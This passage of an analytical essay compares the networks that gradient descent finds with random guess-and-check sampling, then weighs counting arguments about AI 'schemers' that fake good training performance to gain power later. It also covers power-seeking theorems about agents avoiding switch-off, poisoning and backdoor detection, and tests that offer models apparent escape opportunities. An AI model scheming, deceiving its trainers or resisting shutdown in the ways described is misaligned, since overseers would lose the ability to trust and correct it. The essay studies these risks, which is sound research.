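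Simplicity bias therefore favours the intended rule only if that rule is simple for the network. The single unit with 27 weight settings is an extreme case. Its inputs are the correct answer, x1, and the flag, x2, and the test uses only cases where the flag is 0. Three settings pass, computing x1, x1 OR x2, and x1 AND NOT x2. A random draw from these three gives the intended rule with probability 1/3 and never gives the reversing rule, because a single unit can't compute XOR. If the first input is instead y1 = x1 XOR x2, as in the second formula language, the same three weight settings pass. One of them computes y1, now the reversing rule, and none computes the intended rule.

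## Whether gradient descent draws from the same distribution

Engineers draw a single set of weights and improve it by gradient descent, rather than drawing networks at random until one passes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses only a few training examples at each step.

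In the comments on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, zulupineapple compared this to picking a random point on a world map and then finding the nearest point 2 km above sea level. The search follows a rule, but zulupineapple considered the result random in a significant sense. The commenter admitted that keeping only random points already at 2 km would give a different distribution, but said the two distributions would "most likely be close".

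Picking random points on a map and keeping those above 2 km can give very different results from starting at a random point and walking to the nearest ground above 2 km. Suppose a mountain has 10 square kilometres of ground above that height, and a plateau at the far edge of the map has 990. Filtering random points picks the mountain 1% of the time. But if half of the map is closer to the mountain than to the plateau, walking leads to the mountain about half the time. Filtering weights each high region by its own area, while walking weights it by the area of the map closest to it. The walk also stops at the edge of the high ground, whereas most filtered points lie further in.

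One way to find neural network weights that fit the training data is to sample weights at random and keep those that fit. Another is to run gradient descent from a random start. Researchers have been testing since about 2020 whether the two methods produce similar distributions.

### The first comparisons

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2020) compares each function's posterior probability under random weights with how often SGD ends at that function when it trains a network to zero error. The posterior probability is how often guess and check would return the function. The two probabilities correlated closely, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that networks' preference for simple functions is already present with random weights and does not come mainly from SGD.

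This supports zulupineapple's guess, with two reservations. First, two sets of probabilities that span many orders of magnitude can correlate closely even if corresponding values differ by a factor of a hundred. Second, Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison relied on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation in 2022 by running guess and check directly. They found that it generalised about as well as SGD on very simple tasks. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that gradient descent finds good networks mainly because most of the available networks are good.

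Peleg and Hein attributed part of this result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. In one experiment, they used SGD and guess and check to find 2,000 networks each that correctly classified 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a smaller, standard initialization scale, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

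The scale of the starting weights matters because SGD can keep lowering the loss after every label is right, by making the network more confident. If the weights are large, the network is very confident as soon as it gets the labels right, so the loss is tiny and training practically stops. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary between the two classes further from the training images. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by the same positive number doesn't change any label.

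Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks they had found by guess and check. These networks made no training errors, yet further training made nearly all of them more accurate on new images. So better networks exist, but they occupy too little of the space for random draws to find them often. Wider networks made SGD more accurate and left the accuracy of guess and check about the same, while extra layers tended to make both less accurate.

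### What continued training does to a flag

The single unit from the previous section, which outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0, shows how this difference can affect untested behaviour. The right answer is still x1, but w1, w2 and b are now continuous, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The unit passes if b is at most zero and w1 + b is greater than zero. The value of w2 doesn't affect whether it passes, because the flag, x2, is 0 in every training case. After deployment, when the flag is 1, the unit gives the right answers only if w2 lies between −(w1 + b) and −b. Under guess and check, 38% of the units that pass meet this condition.

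Gradient descent leaves w2 at its random starting value, since changing it doesn't affect the training loss. But with the usual loss for classification, w1 and b keep moving after the unit gets both answers right. If they reach w1 = 10 and b = −5, the unit goes wrong after deployment only if w2 is above 5 or below −5, which has a probability below one in a million. Gradient descent then almost always gives the intended rule, compared with 38% of the time for random sampling, even though both methods produce units with perfect training scores.

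If the input is y1 = x1 XOR x2 instead, gradient descent almost always produces the reversing rule. In this example, training strengthens the preference for a rule that ignores the flag, given the inputs the unit receives, and whether that makes the unit safer depends on those inputs.

### Counting networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues used the random walk described in the previous section to go beyond Peleg and Hein's limit of 32 training images. The walk follows the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's states at each energy.

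Each step flips between three and nine weights. Suppose the algorithm currently estimates that 1,000 times as many settings have 66% test accuracy as have 70%. It always accepts a move from 66% to 70%, but accepts the reverse move only once in 1,000 attempts. If the estimate is right, the walk spends equal time at both accuracies. If the walk visits one accuracy too often, the algorithm raises its estimate for that accuracy, which makes further visits less likely. These corrections get smaller as the visits even out, and the final estimates give the relative numbers of settings.

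Pakman and colleagues then trained the same networks with gradient descent. Because the weights can only be −1 or 1, they can't be changed in small steps, so the team used a method that adjusts continuous weights and converts them to −1 or 1 when it runs the network. On MNIST digits, the basic network trained this way reached 58.7% accuracy after 30 images and 88.5% after 600, compared with 28.5% and 75.0% for typical random networks.

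The table gives the trained networks' lead over typical random ones, in percentage points. "Full" means that each training step used all the images, and "SGD" means that each step used a small batch. The largest network had 151,862 weights, about twice as many as the smallest.

| Task and network | Full, 30 | Full, 300 | Full, 600 | SGD, 30 | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
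| Digits, extra layer | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider layer | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, basic | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, extra layer | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider layer | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every lead is smaller at 600 images than at 30, but most of the drop comes before 300. Four of the twelve leads grow again between 300 and 600: both leads for the digit network with an extra layer, and the SGD leads for the basic and deeper clothing networks. The largest increase is from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The accuracy of the trained networks varied by several points in these cases, so the increases may be noise.

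Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. Measuring gradient descent's lead over random networks in percentage points somewhat overstates how far the two converge, because the lead has to shrink as both approach 100% accuracy. For the basic digit network, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the convergence there is more convincing.

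Similar average accuracy also doesn't imply similar distributions. As the training set grew, the random networks clustered more tightly around their typical accuracy. With 600 digits, presumably very few of the random networks that pass score 88.5%, yet gradient descent routinely finds networks that do.

### Cases where random networks do better

Experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, point the other way. They treated a network's weights as the positions of atoms and its training loss as their energy, so they could use simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is the entropy, so the highest-entropy networks at a given loss are the typical ones.

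Typical networks with a low loss did at least as well as trained ones in all four kinds of task: separating two spirals, predicting house prices, recognising images and predicting a property of polymers. For handwritten digits, a typical network scored about 76% on new images and SGD about 68%, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned SGD's settings and averaged over 200 runs.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, since Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the digit experiment used 250 training images, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues found trained networks ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points. But its network had only 362 weights, which gives about 0.7 images per weight, compared with 0.004 for the basic binary network at 300 images. Perhaps data have to be plentiful relative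 to the network's size. Yang and colleagues also compared networks with the same low loss, which can be a stricter condition than getting every training label right.

The advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks got wider. On a spiral task, it disappeared when the layers reached 1,000 units, or just over a million weights in total. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps SGD more than random sampling.

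Gradient descent can also settle too early on a solution that doesn't generalise. This can happen in tasks that show grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. The talk *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and becomes glass instead of a crystal. In these tasks, the advantage of typical networks was larger than in the earlier experiments.

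Even when both methods generalise perfectly, the resulting networks can behave differently later. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with trained ones on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. After both kinds of network had memorised new, noisy data, the high-entropy ones still got about 95% of the original test right, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. Before that, the two kinds had not differed in their scores or in what they computed on the original test, which suggests that a full comparison of the distributions would have to look beyond accuracy.

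### A case with proofs

Results from experiments this small may depend on tuning. Alexander and colleagues instead proved their results about width and depth in matrix factorization. The learner reconstructs a table as a product of matrices, given only some weighted sums of the table's entries. In one of their experiments, the table had 25 entries and the learner was given 15 sums. The correct table had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. Such a table depends on only nine independent numbers, so 15 sums are enough for a learner biased toward simple tables to find it.

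When the matrices are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random contributions, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Under this prior, the sums that the learner has seen carry no information about anything they leave undetermined, so guess and check does no better there than a random draw that ignores the data. The prior therefore acts like the uniform prior over functions. For a bell-curve prior, the remaining benefit of the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds in a case of this kind, so the two methods provably differ.

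Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so a deep factorization has the right bias, towards low rank, before it is fitted to any data. The probability that guess and check fits the training data but fails on the remaining data falls in proportion to one over the depth.

The width theorem covers activations such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, but not ReLU. It also keeps how closely the learner must fit the data fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still work with a much stricter test. The depth theorem requires a linear network, a rank-one table and weights rescaled so that their product keeps a constant size. Although these conditions are narrow, the theorems refute any general claim that the search method makes no difference.

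### How much space a trained network occupies

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely a random draw would be to land near a given trained network, rather than sampling networks that pass the test. Scherlis and Belrose move from the trained weights in a random direction and measure how far they can go before the network's predictions change by more than a small amount. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the volume in which the network behaves almost the same.

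In n dimensions, each direction contributes to a region's volume in proportion to how far the region extends that way, raised to the power n. For a network with 31 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. A few unusually long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often along weights that can change a lot without much effect, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

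The estimated probability of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, at random from the prior is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits (39 bits per weight). This is the probability before any test is applied, so it doesn't show that the trained model is unusual among networks that pass the same test. After the test, the odds of drawing one passing network rather than another depend on the ratio of their prior probabilities. If every network that predicts text equally well is just as improbable, a random passing network could still be much like Pythia.

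Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to perform poorly on a separate set of images. The poisoned version had a low training loss but generalised worse, and it occupied a smaller volume at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For about the first 30,000 steps, however, it occupied the larger volume, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. So a large volume can also mean that a network has learned little.

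The difference in the final volumes was visible even on training images where the two versions behaved indistinguishably. This is encouraging for detecting hidden behaviour, and Scherlis and Belrose hope the method will eventually help find backdoors or scheming. But their comparison doesn't give a general ratio between well-behaved and badly behaved networks, and a behaviour that needs little extra machinery might change the volume too little to detect.

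They doubt the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training draws exactly from the posterior. In a valley of the loss with steep sides and a gentle slope along its length, gradient descent removes errors in the steep directions much faster than in the gentle one, so its endpoints aren't distributed like the posterior. They find it more plausible that training ends in each valley with probability proportional to the valley's volume, however the endpoints are distributed inside it.

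The single-unit example shows that this weaker version may not be enough. All of the unit's passing weights lie in one connected valley, yet guess and check produced the intended rule 38% of the time and long training produced it almost always. If the intended and dangerous functions lie in the same valley, its volume doesn't determine which one training produces.

A more direct test of zulupineapple's analogy would measure the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume corresponds to the area on the map from which people would walk to a particular mountain. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring it as future work.

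### Frontier models

The comparisons with trained networks mostly involve tasks that are trivial for a modern model. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, Pakman and colleagues used 600, and Yang and colleagues used 2,500 in a test of distinguishing deer from frogs. Yang and colleagues' largest network had about a million weights, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. The trends with width and depth already differ between these small experiments, so there is little basis for extrapolating them to frontier models.

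Passing the test also has to be defined differently for language models. An image classifier can label every training image correctly, but no language model predicts every word of its training text, so researchers have to choose how low the loss must be, and different choices could select very different networks. Later training usually starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for outputs it produces itself, so there may be no fixed list of inputs and required outputs to filter random networks with.

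The choice of optimiser may also matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, partly cancel the extra space that a network's design gives to simple functions. If so, two engineers who use the same network and data but different optimisers are effectively using different priors. These experiments measured accuracy on small tasks, not how often either method produces a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. People who argue about scheming still often rely on them to treat a trained model as a typical passing network.

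## Counting the models that would scheme

The test is now good performance in training, and the dangerous programs are schemers. These are models that perform well because they expect it to bring power later, for themselves or for other AIs. The best-known argument for expecting schemers is based on counting the goals that a passing model could have. It includes no estimate of program length or weight volume, so it depends on whether the count is a fair guide to probability.

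### Carlsmith's argument and doubts

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument for models that pursue goals and understand how their training works. Suppose that training rewards a model for gold coins it collects within an episode, meaning the period whose results training pushes the model to care about. Four kinds of model would score well:

- a model that wants gold coins within the episode
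- a model that wants something that goes with them, such as round gold things, if every round gold thing in training is a coin
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins to improve its chances of getting it.

A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, because the goal alone must lead it to collect the coins. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since wanting paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time would give it the same reason to collect coins now. More of the goals that pass the test therefore belong to schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

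The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy. In the usual story, a model that scores well prevents training from changing its goals, and later gets a chance to act on them. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, because training might keep changing the goals, or the chance might never come. If scheming doesn't work, a model that wants staples has no reason to collect coins, and most of the goals in the count would lead a model to fail the test.

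Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't endorse it. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet people build cars, so a count means little until we know how strong the selection is. The result also depends on what one counts. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. The probability that he had Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is. Training might similarly favour one kind of model as a whole, however many goals belong to the other kinds.

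Carlsmith also gives an example in which there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would be enough to find a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the ratio stays at 2^100 to 1 during steps on which schemers and non-schemers perform equally well. Carlsmith hopes that training will favour non-schemers mainly because schemers need extra reasoning, which might lower their performance.

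Carlsmith does find the "hazy" counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since that is one goal among very many. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled, and worries that it may seem convincing partly because the people around Carlsmith take scheming seriously.

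Carlsmith estimates an overall probability of about 25% that a model would scheme if it is goal-directed, is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary training on long, varied tasks. This estimate also reflects other arguments for and against scheming.

### The same count for memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether trained networks generalise, a question whose answer is already known. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore more networks that memorise, so by this reasoning training should, other things equal, produce one of them.

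Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though almost all functions that fit those problems get most of the others wrong. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 of these gets even half of the remaining problems right.

Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of images. These networks had almost perfect training scores but less than 53% accuracy on new images, where guessing gives 50%. Many were close, in weight space, to a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy.

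Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes deserve equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But it also implies that dice will often balance on a corner if we apply it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, and that every event has a probability of 50% if we apply it to "it happens or it doesn't". They think the hazy argument relies on the same principle, since there are also many ways to overfit and still score well. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

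This seems to be a decisive objection to equal weights. It agrees with the experiments on random networks, where a few simple functions had much of the probability. But it doesn't show that the correct weights favour honest models. Unlike a memoriser, a schemer can add numbers it has never seen and collect coins in new levels, because it tries to do well on anything that looks like a test. The evidence that networks generalise comes mostly from inputs much like the training data, whereas a schemer behaves differently from an honest model when it has a real chance to gain power.

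Carlsmith replies in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by extending the Bob example. Suppose the town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. Counting venues would have led us to expect a cinema, but that mistake tells us little about what Bob likes to eat. Carlsmith argues that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a network, and that finding out it doesn't happen need not settle whether models would scheme.

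Another commenter pointed out that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so. This fits Teney and colleagues' suggestion that engineers kept whatever worked. Nobody has yet done as much work on preventing scheming, and that work would be harder, because failures to generalise show up in a test score and scheming may not.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the same essay, agreed that the strict argument is very weak and the hazy one weak, but thought it was too early to give a figure as low as 0.1%. He found it more plausible that schemers would arise because developers accidentally reward them. That could happen even if the counting argument fails, because it doesn't depend on a count of goals.

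### Hubinger's reply about what to count

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, whereas the argument should count programs or weight settings under a realistic prior. Hubinger's example was a few data points that lie on a line. A great many programs draw that line, since adding comments or other useless code to the shortest one doesn't change what it draws. Counting functions misses this, because it counts the line only once while counting a great many functions that memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. A count that includes all the programs can favour the line, so a counting argument under such a prior doesn't predict overfitting.

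This is correct, and it is the same point as the one about the free weights of a small network inside a large one. Critics doubted that it described the original argument. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had compared an AI that shares its makers' values to Christ, one that looks up what they want to Martin Luther, and one that behaves well for fear of the consequences to Blaise Pascal. Hubinger said there was essentially one Christ but a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. A critic replied that there can't be only one Christ in weight space, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level summary, and acknowledged that people had written up little good formal analysis of the question.

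A simple model with a length-based prior shows what such an analysis would need. Suppose that a planner has a separate place for its goal, and let

- g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal,
- s be the number of extra bits of code that a schemer needs, and
- q be the total weight of all the goals that would motivate scheming.

The weights of self-delimiting goals sum to at most one, so q is at most one, however many goals there are. Leaving out the code that all the models share, the honest model has weight 2^-g and the schemers together have weight q × 2^-s. The odds in favour of a schemer are therefore

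q × 2^(g − s).

Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, so picking one takes about 50 bits. With g = 50, s = 20 and q = 1/2, the odds are about 500 million to one in favour of a schemer. If the intended goal is so prominent in the model's thinking that 10 bits pick it out, the odds are about 2,000 to one in favour of the honest model. The number of schemer goals is enormous in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether specifying the intended goal takes more bits than adding scheming does.

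Carlsmith uses the 50-bit figure to argue the opposite, that schemers gain almost nothing from simpler goals. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits take up only 50 of a model's trillion parameters. Under a length-based prior, though, a program that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as likely, so the answer again depends on how real training penalizes complexity.

The value of s depends on which abilities we assume the model already has. Deception requires long-term planning, which neither a random network nor an early language model such as GPT-2 can do. A commenter conceded that this counts against schemers in general, but replied that the argument is about powerful AIs that already plan and understand their situation, so training must already have produced these abilities. A program that works out the consequences of its actions may need very little extra code to infer that good behaviour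 serves its goals. Christiano's simulated universes likewise needed no instruction to deceive. Conditioning on these abilities therefore makes s small, but the conclusion then doesn't apply to models without them. The same commenter accepted that the argument provides negligible evidence if, for other reasons, scheming by powerful AIs isn't a realistic possibility.

A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting still contributes once goals have weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value of its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. A defender replied that one multiplies each possibility by its weight and adds up the results. Any probability calculation does this, though, and the counting argument then loses its main attraction, which was that it seemed to work without weights.

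The model also assumes a separate place for the goal. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in explaining the rest, so counting goals would be legitimate if goals explain an AI's behaviour. Belrose and Pope deny that they do. They expect networks to learn many habits that apply in different situations, which people may or may not summarise as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital, although its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits.

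This is a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from the name of its internal objective. It is weaker as a prediction about future AIs because, as Barnett observed, people will probably build systems to pursue goals in the ordinary sense. A system that pursues a goal through many overlapping habits could still scheme, but the formula above would no longer give the probability that it does.

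### Going right and getting the coin

The reviewer cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) against the simple counting argument. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right and ignored it. The intended goal, getting the coin, had given the same results in training as going right, and the agent had learned to go right.

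So far this supports people who worry about untested behaviour. But the agent learned to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in only a couple of percent of the training episodes, even though a huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes and failed on others. As in the three-bit example, a few cases that separated the two main candidates were enough, because the other candidates had little prior weight.

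The reviewer concluded that "there are many ways to perform well in training" is a poor general reason to expect the wrong goal. That seems right for agents like this one. But a schemer that understood its training would also fetch the coin wherever the designers put it, as long as it thought they were still testing it. Moving the coin therefore rules out the goal "go right" but not "maximise staples, and get the coin in the meantime". To distinguish the staples goal from the intended one, the designers would need a case in which the schemer believes it can safely stop pretending.

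### Chords, maps and legs

The principle of indifference also fails in geometry. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, touching the circle at its three corners, and draw a chord "at random". Joseph Bertrand's paradox concerns the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Three ways of choosing the chord give three answers:

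- **Two random points on the circle.** Rotate the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
- **A random distance along a radius.** Choose a point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2.
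- **A random midpoint in the disc.** The midpoint has to fall in a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and "random chord" doesn't specify what. If somebody drops straws on a circle painted on the floor, the way they drop them determines the answer, which we could measure.

A LessWrong post from May 2026 applies this to the goals of future AIs. Counting goals reduces a complicated mind to a point in a space that is easier to think about. The post compares this to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. How much of the space dangerous goals seem to occupy depends on how minds are mapped to it. The post therefore rejects confident predictions of disaster or safety based on such a space, and recommends studying how training selects models.

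A commenter replied that the choice of map hardly matters, because almost every way of spreading probability over minds gives friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information about what humans value. The commenter argued that some of the possible weight settings of an immense network would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would produce a friendly one.

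This is a better argument than a count in any single space, and for untrained networks it is probably right. But it is still a counting argument, over spaces instead of goals, as the post's author noticed. It also leaves out the specific information that training adds. To illustrate, the commenter made up numbers on the spot, putting the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9,999, then raising it to about 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. In this example, very little of the final estimate comes from the initial count.

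The post's author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, since most would presumably produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces intelligent animals with legs quite easily. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, similarly compares counting arguments to creationhist calculations that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Those calculations ignore selection at each step and the similarity between working proteins. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get from one to the other without starting again. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier systems rather than drawing minds at random.

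The answer refutes any argument that a feature is improbable just because it is rare. But evolution made legs common because animals with legs did better. Training makes honesty common in the same way only if honest models score better than schemers, or if the search tends to reach honest models first. Schemers may score just as well, so Gyges's point about starting from human data, which concerns where the search begins, may be more useful than the analogy with selection.

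### Theorems about most permutations

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to avoid the choice of prior by proving a theorem about every distribution over goals. Thorstad presents a simplified version of their model. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, so a goal is an assignment of rewards to states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a set that contains a relabelled copy of the first. If the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, then by the theorem the action with more options "tends to be optimal". This means, for any distribution over goals, at least as many of its permutations favour that action as favour the other.

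Consider an agent that can switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, can make tea or coffee. That gives three outcomes, and an optimal agent heads for the one its goal ranks highest. Suppose that its designers have made it likely to accept being off, so that "off" ranks highest with probability 90%, tea with 6% and coffee with 4%. A permutation keeps these three numbers and gives them to different outcomes:

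| Off | Tea | Coffee | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 6% | 90% | 4% | 94% |
| 4% | 90% | 6% | 96% |
| 6% | 4% | 90% | 94% |
| 4% | 6% | 90% | 96% |

Staying on is the better bet in four of the six rows. Other starting numbers wouldn't favour switching off in more rows, because at most one of three probabilities that sum to one can exceed a half, and that probability belongs to "off" in only two of the six permutations. If the agent had a million options after staying on, fewer than one permutation in a million would favour switching off.

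Yet there is a 90% probability that this agent, whose goal comes from the first row, wants to switch off. The theorem holds for its distribution but gives the wrong prediction about its behaviour. The other rows describe what would happen if the designers had made it keen on tea or coffee instead, and the theorem gives no reason to think those rows are as plausible as the first. Treating all six rows as equally likely applies the principle of indifference again, this time to distributions instead of goals.

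A plausible prior need not give all permutations equal weight. Specifying an arbitrary relabelling of 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,500 bits, so under a length-based prior most permutations of a simple distribution would have almost no weight. Swapping "off" with one other outcome takes far fewer bits to specify, and there are 999 such swaps. But by the same Kraft argument as for programs with added triggers, all the relabelled versions together still have less weight than the original if the instruction to relabel takes extra bits. Which version counts as the original depends on the language, as with green and grue.

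The theorem does show that a distribution that treats all outcomes alike favours staying on, with probability 2/3 in this example and close to one if there are many things to do. Anyone who expects an agent to accept being switched off therefore needs a reason to do with the off switch itself, such as training for it. This is a precise version of the claim that friendliness requires specific information.

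Thorstad shows that the result is easy to change by describing the outcomes differently. Replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless dream states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has three final outcomes and the only others are tea and coffee, an agent drawn from a distribution that treats all five alike goes to Dreamland with probability 60%. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favour it. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike. But then the result depends on how the agent values outcomes, not how many there are, and the argument that agents would avoid the off switch loses its support too. If one instead accepts that agents would choose Dreamland, designers can easily make them harmless by including it among their options.

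Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theorem to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. They speculated that, for most settings of the reward function, advanced reinforcement learning would train agents that tend to seek power. "Most settings" has the same problem as "most permutations", because designers don't choose a reward function at random and usually discard the ones that work badly.

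Gallow starts from a random draw of desires. By Thorstad's account, an agent with such desires would favour only a few means: keeping its options open, preserving its current aims and leaving less of the future to chance. This doesn't amount to a general desire for power. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Wanting to have an option is also different from wanting to make it as secure as possible.

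This is far from enough to predict a catastrophe, which requires showing that AIs would value power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad also imagines somebody who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would count against helping her, but this is no reason to fear that a reasonably decent person will harm her.

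This critique is a strong objection to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. It is less reassuring about how training will turn out, since it doesn't show that designers can give an AI the moral motivation that Thorstad's passer-by has. The theorems also include no behavioural test, so applying them to trained models would require removing the goals that do badly in training. A schemer's goals would remain only if scheming helped it do well in training.

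### The missing step on each side

People who expect schemers need to show that real training gives more total weight to long-term goals that motivate scheming than to goals directly connected with the task. Neither counting models nor proving a theorem about permutations can show this. They also need to show that scheming is a good strategy for achieving the model's goals.

People who expect few schemers need to show that training favours non-schemers over schemers with the same training score, and the success of networks on new images doesn't show this. Belrose and Pope suggest some biases that might, including the tendency of networks to change their outputs gradually as inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is free to act. This might be a disadvantage, but Belrose and Pope don't measure how large it is, and a model that reasons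 well already responds to small differences in wording.

The most direct evidence would come from training many models that differ only in starting weights and data order, and counting the schemers among those that score equally well. Ordinary tests can't identify them, because schemers would pass. Carlsmith suggests giving models apparent opportunities to escape, making them honest offers, such as computing power to use as they like, and examining their internal workings. A model that suspects a trap could still behave well, so the results would be more convincing if the internal evidence matched the behaviour.

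It also matters when a model acquires its goals. A model can't pretend until it understands its training, so before then any long-term goal that lowers its score is at a disadvantage. If researchers found that models usually settle on the intended goal that early and keep it afterwards, the huge number of alternative goals would matter much less. If goals often changed later without lowering the score, Carlsmith's worry would be harder to dismiss.

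## A pretrained language model as the prior

Developers who want a language model to behave in a new way usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, rather than from random weights. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which serve as the test, until it answers them as required. The model's behaviour on other inputs depends heavily on the text it learned first, so many researchers think of the pretrained model as a prior and of fine-tuning as conditioning that prior.

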